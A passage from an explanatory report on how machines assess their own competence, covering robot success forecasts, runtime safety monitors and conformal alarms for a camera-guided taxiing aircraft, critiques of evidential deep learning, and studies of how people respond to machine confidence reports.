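The first input addresses the problem with the damaged wheel, since it can show that the neighbors are far away.

The researchers scored discrimination from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). They measured calibration using expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted forecasts into ten bands, took the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band. If forecasts in one band average 85% but 60% of those tasks succeed, the gap is 25 points.

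They compared the second model with two standard corrections, each of which fits a curve that converts old forecasts into new ones. Platt calibration fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits one that never goes down. They also retrained the first model with the extra data the second model had used.

| Model | Charger: discrimination | Charger: calibration error | Blocks: discrimination | Blocks: calibration error |
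|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First model, extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

For the charger, Platt calibration also cut the calibration error to 0.7%, and isotonic regression cut it to 1.3%. Neither changed discrimination much, because both keep the forecasts in nearly the same order, just as adding 35 points to Robot C's reports would.

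The first model's error of 24.4% on the real robot is large. When an operator saw "80%", the task might have had little better than an even chance of success. Earlier tests could not reveal this error because they measured only discrimination.

The second model's advantage is harder to judge because the first model's 0.774 measures how well it separates successes from failures, while the second's 0.948 measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. Software could put the two models' outputs on the same scale. For example, if the first model predicts failure and the second gives that prediction a 90% chance of being right, the chance of success is 10%. Cao and colleagues left combining the models to future work.

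The test data also came from the same kinds of faults as the training data. The researchers did not rerun the damaged wheel, the case where a second check was most needed. They also don't say whether they kept all the moments of a run together in either the training set or the test set. If they didn't, every score in the table may be too high, as with SRI's decision trees.

### A camera that steers an aircraft

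Assured Autonomy was a separate DARPA program, and one of its main test problems was an experimental Boeing system that taxis an aircraft without a pilot's input. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, describe a camera mounted on the wing and pointed toward the nose. A neural network of about 100 layers uses the camera's images to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error, which is the distance from the nose wheel to the centerline, and its heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft and the runway. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer.

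Aviation authorities can't approve a learned network in the usual way. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers must show that the software meets its requirements and does nothing else. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that engineers can't trace anything in such a network back to a requirement. His team at Collins Aerospace therefore tried to make the whole aircraft safe even if the network behaves unexpectedly. The company worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute.

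The Collins monitor has three independent ways to estimate the cross-track error. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. If GPS is unavailable or less accurate, the monitor uses a conventional vision program that looks for the painted line. If both fail, it adds up accelerations from the aircraft's inertial sensors, starting from the last good position. One component selects the estimate with the highest confidence, and another issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The team generated both components from formal specifications, along with mathematical proofs that the components meet those specifications.

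Another check tests whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, much as MindfuL's novelty alarm does. Collins used this check only to help decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or stopping.

The monitor has a slow command because stopping on a runway without good reason is undesirable. It uses the aircraft's current position and the position where it would come to rest. Suppose the aircraft is 0.5 meters off the centerline, veering away at 5 degrees, and can brake at 2 meters per second squared. At 10 meters per second, it needs 25 meters to stop and would end up 2.7 meters off the line. At 5 meters per second, it needs 6.25 meters and would end up 1.0 meter off. Slowing down also gives the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates.

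To produce failures, the engineers trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened to maintain safety in both cases. He doesn't give the number of runs, the aircraft's largest deviation or the number of unnecessary stops. The demonstration shows that the design can work, but an airport could not use it to estimate how often the aircraft would leave the runway or block it.

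These failures were also easier to handle, because a change in the light affects the camera but not GPS, so the preferred check kept working when the network didn't. Loss of GPS in fog would be harder, because the backup vision program depends on seeing the same painted line as the network. The proofs don't help there, since they cover how the software handles position estimates and not whether the estimates are right.

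### A running probability of staying near the line

Asaadi and colleagues at the engineering company KBR took a more statistical approach to the same aircraft. Professional pilots had set the acceptable limit at 2 meters to either side of the centerline. The KBR software calculates the probability that the aircraft is within that limit and updates it as the aircraft moves. It combines the camera image, the network's two estimates, an alarm for unusual images and the aircraft's previous position. It can also forecast the probability a short time ahead by running the calculation forward without new observations.

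Asaadi and colleagues drew their data from a commercial flight simulator, with an aircraft taxiing at constant speed under clear or overcast skies between 7:30 a.m. and 2 p.m. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists other conditions an autonomous taxiing system must handle, including night, rain, low visibility and crosswinds.

The KBR model may overstate the probability that the aircraft is within the 2-meter limit when its inputs are unfamiliar. It divides the aircraft's position into nine ranges, seven of them inside the limit. When the observations don't resemble its training data, the model returns a uniform distribution, which Asaadi and colleagues consider an advantage. If that means an equal chance for each range, the reported probability of being within the limit is seven-ninths, or 78%, even when the inputs give no useful information about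 position. Spreading the probability evenly over the width of a 30-meter runway would give about 13%.

### Setting an alarm with conformal prediction

A monitor needs a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to choose one from past cases with a guaranteed error rate. It doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the data. Suppose engineers have 99 earlier taxi runs in which they know the aircraft's true position. They give each run a score, here the largest error in the network's estimate at any point during the run. They will accept a 10% chance that a new run's error exceeds the threshold. With *n* calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

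*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90.

The brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest score is 0.6 meters, the monitor treats every position estimate as accurate to within 0.6 meters. Under a 2-meter limit, an estimate of 1.2 meters from the centerline is acceptable, but 1.5 meters is not, because the true distance could be 2.1 meters.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new score then has an equal chance of taking any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. Ties can only raise that figure.

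The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. The true coverage for any one set varies around that average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each kind of run. If nine runs in ten are dry, the monitor could be right on 99% of dry runs and 9% of wet ones and still average 90%.

Scoring whole runs matters because neighboring camera frames are nearly identical, so errors can cluster. A 30-second run at ten frames a second has 300 frames. If engineers calibrated on single frames, a 10% error rate would allow 30 bad frames, which could all fall in one 3-second stretch. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) point out that existing conformal methods didn't cover repeated, correlated predictions within a run, and they adapted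 one to do so.

Their monitor, developed at Stanford with NASA funding, uses conformal prediction to set an alarm for failures of the camera network. If engineers record the anomaly score at the moment of failure in 99 failed runs and set the alarm at the 10th smallest score, it will catch at least 90% of new failures on average. This holds even if the anomaly score is useless, but then the alarm will also go off in about 90% of healthy runs. A better score reduces false alarms without changing the guarantee.

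The system also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but a delivery drone that drops when its camera fails may land in trees or on a road. Sinha and colleagues' controller therefore plans two routes at every step, one for the normal task and one to a safe place that the drone can still reach if the network fails. It adjusts the normal route so that there is always a route to safety.

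### When it starts to rain

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new run is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the 99 calibration runs were on a dry runway and rain triples every error. A wet run stays within the 0.6-meter threshold only if its error would have been 0.2 meters or less on a dry runway. If 30% of dry runs were that accurate, coverage falls from 90% to 30%. The monitor would still report a margin of 0.6 meters because its calculation does not account for rain.

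Sinha and colleagues trained a neural network on camera images from clear mornings and used it to taxi a simulated aircraft 20 times. Rain began 20 seconds into each run. The network's estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

The proposed fix is to recalibrate the alarm in the new conditions. Before using an aircraft in Europe that was trained on American runways, engineers would make some trial runs there and reset the alarm. Sinha and colleagues report that this kept the simulated aircraft safe with few false alarms, and that it took orders of magnitude fewer examples than training the network. Recalibration works for changes that engineers can anticipate and sample, but if the first snowstorm comes after the European trials, the guarantee again no longer applies.

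Two other repairs are common in statistics. Engineers can give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. If a tenth of the calibration runs were wet but half of future runs will be, each wet run should count nine times as much as a dry one. This requires some wet calibration runs and a good estimate of how many future runs will be wet. Alternatively, the software can widen its margin after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. This can hold the long-run error rate near 10% as conditions drift, but the software must receive the true position soon after each estimate. It also widens the margin only after a miss, which may be too late for an aircraft near the edge of a runway.

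*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a proof of concept that warns test pilots before a maneuver becomes unsafe. It combines a model that predicts the flight with nearest-neighbor classification and conformal prediction. A warning can cause distribution shift, because a pilot who responds to it no longer flies like the pilots in the recorded data. The paper suggests adding models of how people react to the monitor.

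*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) has the neural network that processes the camera images estimate its own uncertainty. The network was more accurate than the baseline designs, and its uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, so other software could use them to detect faults. But landing in unfamiliar weather would raise the same problem as the taxi runs in the rain.

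### Writing code or collecting data

Handwritten checkers take a lot of engineering. The programs that drove the Utah robot to its charger had about 1,100 lines of code, while the self-assessment had more than 2,700. Lines of code are a rough measure, but Cao and colleagues also found that the self-assessment took more work. Designers need to understand every part of the robot, which is difficult if they bought some of its software.

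Developers may not need every checker, though. When Cao and colleagues tried smaller sets on the charger task, each set could distinguish successes from failures well once a tenth of the mission had passed. The sensor checkers alone balanced effort and accuracy well. Extra checkers can still help when others are wrong. In one block run, a slight change in lighting triggered several false violations, but other checkers confirmed that all the blocks were visible, and the software correctly kept forecasting success. The researchers also expect that developers could reuse checkers on robots that share software.

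A learned alarm requires less knowledge of the design but more data. Conformal prediction needs at least 9 calibration runs for a 10% error rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. To guarantee that an alarm catches failures, those runs must be failures. They are easy to produce in a simulator, but running a real aircraft off a runway 999 times is impractical. New conditions also require new runs, whereas a checker for camera noise works in any country.

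In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus (2020) trained software to decide when to switch from an unverified controller to a safe one. The software consistently outperformed a rule designed by people. But it is itself a learned component, so engineers would have to justify it to the aviation authorities just as they would the controller it supervises.

Unlike a single anomaly score, a handwritten checker also identifies which assumption has failed, so an operator can tell a dirty lens from a slipping wheel. It may be best to write checkers for the faults engineers expect and add a learned alarm for the rest. In the Utah experiments, such an alarm might have caught the damaged wheel. The checkers worked in that case, but the forecast relied on runs that were too different.

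Cofer asks whether engineers can make a handwritten monitor and its backup easier to verify than the network. They probably can on a taxiway, because the safety limit is a distance from a painted line and the backup is to stop. The program's next test problem was avoiding other aircraft in flight, where the monitor has to rely on assumptions about what the other pilot will do and the aircraft can't stop.

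## Evidential deep learning, a method for separating doubt from ignorance

Evidential deep learning changes the network itself so that each classification comes with an estimate of how much evidence supports it. Most of the monitors on the taxiing aircraft, by contrast, were separate from the camera network they checked. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposed the method under that name. Kaplan worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which sponsored the research with the UK Ministry of Defence and gave Sensoy a further grant.

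The aim is to tell an ambiguous picture (aleatoric uncertainty) from one that the network has learned nothing about (epistemic uncertainty).

### Why an ordinary classifier can be sure about an unfamiliar image

A network trained on handwritten digits has ten outputs, one for each digit. If someone gives it a photograph of a cat, it still divides all its probability among the ten digits, because it has no output for "none of these". The usual last step, softmax, converts the outputs *z* into probabilities:

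*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

With three classes and outputs of 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding 100 to every output would leave these probabilities unchanged, so softmax discards any information about whether the outputs were high or low overall. It also exaggerates the gaps between outputs. If a strange image happens to double the outputs to 10, 4 and 2, the top probability rises to 99.7%, although the label is no more likely to be right.

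Sensoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by gradually rotating an image of a handwritten 1. A standard network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability in both ranges.

### Evidence and the Dirichlet distribution

The evidential network replaces softmax with a function that turns negative outputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each result is treated as the evidence for one class. Suppose a network that sorts vehicles into tanks, trucks and buses outputs evidence of 8, 1 and 0 for a picture. Adding 1 to each gives 9, 2 and 1, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

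A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. For example, a three-sided die with "tank" and "truck" on two of its sides may be loaded in any way. Before the first roll, every loading is equally plausible, and the distribution's parameters, one for each side, are 1, 1 and 1. Each roll adds 1 to the parameter for the side that came up. After eight tanks and one truck, the parameters are 9, 2 and 1, and the most plausible loadings strongly favor "tank". More rolls in the same proportions would narrow the range of plausible loadings.

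If *e*ₖ is the evidence for class *k* and there are *K* classes, then

αₖ = *e*ₖ + 1, *S* = Σ αₖ, *p*ₖ = αₖ / *S*, *u* = *K* / *S*.

Here the sum *S* is 12, so the class probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, and the uncertainty *u* is 3/12 = 0.25. The other 0.75 is belief in particular classes, with 8/12 for "tank" and 1/12 for "truck". This division comes from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which lets a person assign some belief to "I do not know".

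| Evidence | Class probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 80, 10, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |

An ordinary classifier would output the same probabilities for the third and fourth pictures, but the evidential one outputs strong, conflicting evidence for the third and no evidence for the fourth.

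The comparison with a die has a weak point, which became the center of the later dispute. The network produced the 8 and the 1 from a single picture, not from repeated rolls, so these numbers work as counts only if training makes them behave like counts.

### How the network learns to output evidence

For each training picture, the software minimizes

Σₖ [(*y*ₖ − *p*ₖ)² + *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)/(*S* + 1)],

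where *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the Brier score summed over the classes. The second is the spread of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence grows. If the vehicle in the example is a tank, the loss is 0.097 + 0.031 = 0.128. If it is a truck, the loss is 1.264 + 0.031 = 1.295.

Sensoy and colleagues also wanted the total evidence to shrink toward zero when the network can't classify a picture, so they added a penalty for evidence that supports the wrong classes. The software resets the correct class's parameter to 1 and measures the relative entropy between the resulting distribution and the one with no evidence. If the vehicle is a tank, the parameters become 1, 2 and 1, and the penalty is 0.27. If it is a truck, they become 9, 1 and 1, and the penalty is 2.12. The penalty reaches full weight only after ten passes through the training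 data, because a heavy penalty at the start could push the evidence to zero before the network had learned the classes.

The network isn't trained on unfamiliar pictures. The method relies on such pictures lacking the patterns that the network has learned to treat as evidence, but some will contain them. Sensoy and colleagues mention that a network might learn to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit zero. It could then confidently classify a picture of a car wheel as a zero.

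### The tests of 2018

The original tests used LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, and two collections of small images. On handwritten digits, the evidential network was 99.3% accurate and the standard one 99.4%. On photographs of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, the evidential network was 83% accurate and the standard one 76%, while the best rival methods reached 84%. The evidential network therefore estimated uncertainty with little or no loss of accuracy.

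To test the networks on unfamiliar images, Sensoy and colleagues gave the digit network letters and the photograph network pictures of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer. Any class the networks chose would be wrong, so the ideal response was to spread the probability evenly across the classes. The evidential network came much closer to this than the other networks. On the rotated 1, it sharply reduced its class probabilities once the digit had turned about 50 degrees.

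A network that gave every class equal probability, whatever the picture, would have got a perfect score on the unfamiliar images, so that test alone proves little. On the familiar images, the researchers rejected answers with uncertainty above a threshold, and accuracy on the remaining answers rose to 100% as they lowered the threshold. This stronger result shows that the uncertainty score helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

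The researchers also altered images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and compares the answers, was the most accurate method on altered digits, but it was highly confident when wrong. The evidential network made more mistakes but assigned them high uncertainty. The attack was designed only to cause errors. An opponent who knew about the evidence scores could also try to raise the evidence for the wrong class, which would be a harder test.

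### No label for ignorance

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, questioned whether this kind of training can teach a network to estimate its ignorance at all. Minimizing a loss such as the Brier score works for ordinary probabilities because enough outcomes reveal the true chance. Training pictures are labeled with what they show, such as "truck", but not with how unsure the network should be.

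Their main example is a coin. Suppose it has landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and a learner must give a distribution over the possible chances of heads, θ. If the loss is the squared error averaged over that distribution, then

average of (*y* − θ)² = (*y* − mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Any spread adds to the loss, so the loss is lowest when all the weight is on exactly 0.7, whether there have been ten tosses or ten million. An evidential network would therefore minimize its loss by outputting unlimited evidence from the start. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens with any convex loss, a class that includes the common losses.

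The penalty on evidence prevents this, but the developer chooses its weight, λ. The penalty also applies to every training example, so it grows with the amount of data. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the starting assumption counts only once, so the data gradually outweigh it.

Bengs and colleagues add that a fair coin gives the learner little reason to be precise, because random guesses about θ cost hardly more than the right answer. A vague report may then mean only that precision was not worth the penalty. The 2018 loss has this problem too. Suppose a kind of picture has two possible labels, each correct half the time. With equal parameters *a* and the penalty at full weight, the expected loss is

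1/2 + 1/(2(2*a* + 1)) + ln *a* − (*a* − 1)/*a*,

which is smallest when *a* is about 1.12. The ideal network would therefore report an uncertainty of 2/2.24, or 0.89, even after a million such pictures. For a kind of picture that always has the same label, the ideal evidence is unlimited and the uncertainty is zero. A score meant to measure ignorance would largely measure ambiguity.

The paper's simulation is less convincing than its argument. With no penalty, the best distribution was completely certain at every sample size, as the theorem predicts. But with λ at 0.1 and a fair coin, entropy fell from 7.38 after 10 tosses to 1.58 after 100,000, on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance), as epistemic uncertainty should. The results depend almost entirely on λ divided by the number of tosses. For example, entropy is 8.19 both for a λ of 1 with 100 tosses and for a λ of 10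 with 1,000. This suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole data set, although the paper's formula applies it to every example.

### Whether the uncertainty is a mirage

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, agree with the criticism but find errors in the proofs of two of the three theorems by Bengs and colleagues. The proofs assign zero entropy to a distribution concentrated on a single point. For a continuous quantity, the entropy of such a distribution is minus infinity, because a uniform distribution of width *w* has entropy ln *w*, which falls without limit as *w* shrinks. After this correction, the theorem that too small a penalty leads to false certainty fails. The theorem about training with no penalty still stands.

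Shen and colleagues show more generally that many evidential methods train the network toward a fixed target, which depends on the true class probabilities and on λ. When the loss uses logarithms instead of squared errors, each target parameter is 1 plus the true class probability divided by λ. For pictures that show a tank 80% of the time and a truck 20% of the time, the targets are 1 + 0.8/λ for tank and 1 + 0.2/λ for truck.

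| λ | Target parameters | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9, 3, 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 81, 21, 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 801, 201, 1 | 0.003 |

This calculation does not use the number of training pictures. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the network's apparent ignorance to about an eighth without teaching it anything. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is also unreliable, because the aleatoric part changes with λ when it should depend only on the pictures.

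The theorem doesn't quite cover the original method, because Shen and colleagues write the 2018 loss with a penalty on all the evidence, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempted evidence for the correct class. The exemption changes the target, but the target still doesn't depend on the amount of data, as the example with two equally likely labels shows.

Experiments with real networks support the argument. Shen and colleagues trained four related methods on increasing numbers of pictures. Accuracy on new pictures rose, but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

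They argue that evidential networks recognize unfamiliar images well because training makes the total evidence large for familiar ones, so a low total signals an unfamiliar image. An existing type of detector is trained in almost the same way but isn't claimed to measure ignorance. To test this explanation, they replaced the evidential loss with a simple squared error that pushes the parameters toward similar targets, and detection was about as good. Smaller values of λ also improved detection every time, though they only raised the amount of evidence in the network's output.

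### Measuring ignorance with many networks

Shen and colleagues attribute the fault to the use of a single network. They instead train 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the training pictures, and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. With more data, the networks should come to agree on familiar pictures but still disagree on strange ones. A final evidential network then learns to reproduce the spread of their answers, a step called distillation, so that only one network has to run once the system is in use.

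This final network's reported uncertainty did fall toward zero as the training data grew. The scores in the next table measure how well it and the 2018 method distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones after training on a standard set of photographs in ten classes.

| Unfamiliar images | 2018 method | Distilled from 100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.962 | 0.972 |
| Clothing | 0.903 | 0.944 |
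| Other photographs | 0.863 | 0.896 |
| Corrupted versions of the test photographs | 0.987 | 0.982 |

Distillation's gain is modest, given that it requires training a hundred times as many networks. A buyer who only wants to flag unfamiliar images might reasonably choose the method that requires less training. Distillation had a clearer advantage on a harder dataset with 100 classes.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, use a similar standard. They ask how much a network's prediction would vary if researchers repeatedly collected new training data, and conclude that evidential methods don't reproduce this variation. They also note that detecting unfamiliar images requires only a ranking. An analyst with time to check 100 images can pick the 100 with the highest uncertainty, whatever the scale. A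 single reading of "uncertainty 0.25" doesn't help a commander in this way, because a different λ would have produced a different number. Engineers could still use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold on the score, as long as the conditions stayed the same.

### Replies and revised methods

Defenders of the method have mostly conceded the main point and narrowed their claims. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, interpret the evidence as "pseudo-counts" in a generalized form of Bayesian statistics, where the developer decides how much each observation counts. They accept that the uncertainty doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data, and say it measures uncertainty about the class probabilities, assuming the network's learned weights are correct. This makes the mathematics consistent, but it leaves out doubt about the weights, which is much of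 what an operator would want to know about a network with little training.

Their framework also makes the arbitrary choices easier to see. The original method starts every class with a count of 1, so three classes begin with a total of 3. A revised method, R-EDL, lets developers choose this total. With a total of 2, evidence of 8, 1 and 0 gives an uncertainty of 2/11, or 0.18, instead of the original method's 0.25.

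Another revision, RED, addresses a fault in training. When the network's outputs for a picture are all negative, the evidence is zero, and small changes to the network leave it at zero, so the network learns nothing from the picture. RED adds a term that encourages evidence for the correct class. *probly* (2026) describes uncertainty-estimation software that computes evidence with an exponential function, which never reaches zero. Much still depends on the settings the developer chooses. In *probly*, the final penalty weight is 1.0 for one standard image collection and 0.01 for another, ImageNet.

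*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses the method to estimate the relevance of search results from users' clicks. It makes the most modest claim, treating the uncertainty as a heuristic. Training rewards the model for spreading its probability and stops early so that the distribution doesn't collapse to a point. This may give a useful ranking, but the size of the uncertainty depends partly on when training stopped.

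### From pictures to language

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applies the approach to CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. It attributes aleatoric uncertainty to overlapping descriptions and epistemic uncertainty to a lack of evidence, and calculates both from one set of Dirichlet parameters. Shen and colleagues found this division unreliable, so the two figures need testing separately before anyone acts on the difference between them.

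The method is also harder to apply to models that write text, because they choose each word, or piece of a word, from a very large vocabulary. If there are 100,000 choices and each starts with a count of 1, evidence of 100,000 for the right choice gives it a probability of only 50%. A smaller starting total, as R-EDL allows, would raise that probability. But a sentence can continue in many correct ways, so a model may still be unsure of the next word even when it has the facts right. Multiple-choice questions suit the method better because each answer can be a class.

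Retraining a large model is also expensive. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) converts already-trained models, and *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies distillation to language models. Distillation is the better answer to the theoretical criticism, because the final model learns from an actual spread of predictions. But the final model also copies the weaknesses of the models it learns from. If those models were all trained on many repetitions of the same false statement, they will agree on it, and the distilled model will assign it little uncertainty.

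## Whether people decide better when a machine reports its confidence

DARPA's tests left out how people respond to a machine's statements about its competence. Other researchers have tested this with simulated robots, an image-recognition system and language models. Confidence reports usually changed what participants believed or did, but there is much less evidence that the reports improved their decisions.

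### Trust and good decisions

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a machine, and researchers often measure it with a questionnaire. Higher trust isn't always an improvement, because people may already trust the machine too much. Relying on a machine makes sense when it is likely to do better than the person would without it. A good confidence report should therefore raise trust on some tasks and lower it on others.

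Even when an operator's trust matches a robot's ability, the operator may not make better decisions. Robot B succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, and reports those figures. Suppose an operator who steers it by hand would succeed at 70% of either kind. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the team succeeds 70% of the time if either the robot or the operator always drives, but 82.5% of the time if the operator takes over whenever the robot reports 45%. An operator who would succeed at only 40% of either kind should let the robot do every task, with or without reports. The reports would give that operator an accurate picture of the robot but wouldn't change any decisions.

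### Letting the robot drive

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* reports a test of outcome assessment, the Colorado group's method of forecasting success from simulated runs, on 155 people recruited online. Participants played a game in which they had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could let it drive itself, steer it by hand, switch between the two at any time, or abandon the task. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself, and driving into a crater always meant failure. On some tasks the screen showed a message such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

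For some participants, these messages came from 100 simulated runs, while for others the software picked a label at random, from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers also gave some people a robot that drove well and others one that chose its moves at random half the time.

Teams failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with no reports. The paper reports an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 is the maximum. That looks too high, because its test statistic of 19.8 over 904 tasks gives √(19.8/904), or 0.15. The robot's driving skill had a much larger effect, at 0.35.

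Participants also abandoned more tasks when they had a report, so part of the drop in failures may have come from giving up. The bonus rules made giving up reasonable. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost 5 for failing, 3 for abandoning the task, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Steering the robot 30 squares by hand therefore lost them as many points as abandoning the task. A commander who needs the robot to reach a building would rather steer it there than abandon the task.

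The experiment may also understate the value of accurate reports. As the paper describes the method, the software always simulated the skilled driver. If so, its forecasts were too optimistic for people whose robot moved at random half the time.

Participants rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher when they had simulation-based reports, but neither increase was statistically significant. Even these weak results may be too favorable, because the researchers probably counted each questionnaire several times. Two questionnaires from each of 155 people would give about 310 ratings, but the test for this comparison implies about 600. *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) nevertheless lists increased trust among its results. The project page *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making* lists both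 papers under the same 155-person study, so this is not independent evidence.

An accurate report should lower trust in a robot that is about to cross a field of craters, so the lack of a clear rise in trust does not count against the reports. Participants did more of the driving after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "good" and "very good" ones, which is better evidence that their trust matched the robot's competence.

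But people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. A randomly chosen "very good" could lead someone to let the robot drive itself into danger. The experiment shows that a false report can change who drives, but not how many extra failures it causes, because the researchers left the random reports out of their statistical comparison of failures.

All these reports were forecasts made before the task. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a later study in which 21 people worked with a real ground robot that updated its forecast during the mission. The paper gives no results from the study.

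### A robot that explains its detour

Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organization for applied scientific research, studied how trust changes when a robot departs from the plan. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, most of them students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. The team had to reach a supply drop on time, and the participants had to count barrels that might be bombs.

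In a training run, the robot took the planned route over a bridge. During the mission, it left that route and headed for the riverbed. It did this silently for half of the participants, while the others heard it announce a faster route "because the river had dried up."

Trust fell after the silent detour but held steady after the explained one, which left a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The spoken updates did not increase participants' workload or worsen their barrel counts. About half the participants then learned that the riverbed was dry and the team had arrived two minutes early, while the rest learned that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed. Trust ended 1.6 points higher after success than after failure, and the explanation did not significantly change this difference.

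The robot gave the same explanation in both versions, so in the failed missions the explanation was false. Participants couldn't see the river when they heard it, and it preserved their trust either way. This prevented an undeserved loss of trust in the successful missions, but in the failed ones it sustained unwarranted trust in a robot that was leading people to quicksand. Participants had no reason to doubt the explanation, though a statement of how sure the robot was that the riverbed would hold might have given them one.

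The participants also had to follow the robot, so the study can't show whether any of them would have insisted on the bridge. The silent group never heard a robot voice, which could account for part of the difference. Kox and colleagues think this is unlikely, because routine spoken updates during training had no effect on trust.

### Confidence that is ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of inaccurate AI confidence. They asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed. Each person answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

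| Average stated confidence | Users who recognized the error | Adoption rate for the AI's advice | Gain in users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was too high or too low by an average of ten points, users lost about two-fifths of the benefit of its advice. They accepted more wrong suggestions when it was too high and rejected more right ones when it was too low. Most users in both groups thought the confidence was accurate, and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the harm.

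In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told users whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters of the users with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. Users of the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more correct ones, and the warnings did not significantly improve the final results.

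This suggests that engineers should correct a biased confidence figure before anyone sees it, as they could with Robot C's reports. A user who is only warned about the bias has to work out the correction while doing the task. But engineers can correct the figure only if they have a record from similar conditions.

### What readers take from a language model's answer

A language model's answer can convey confidence without giving a figure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured internal confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

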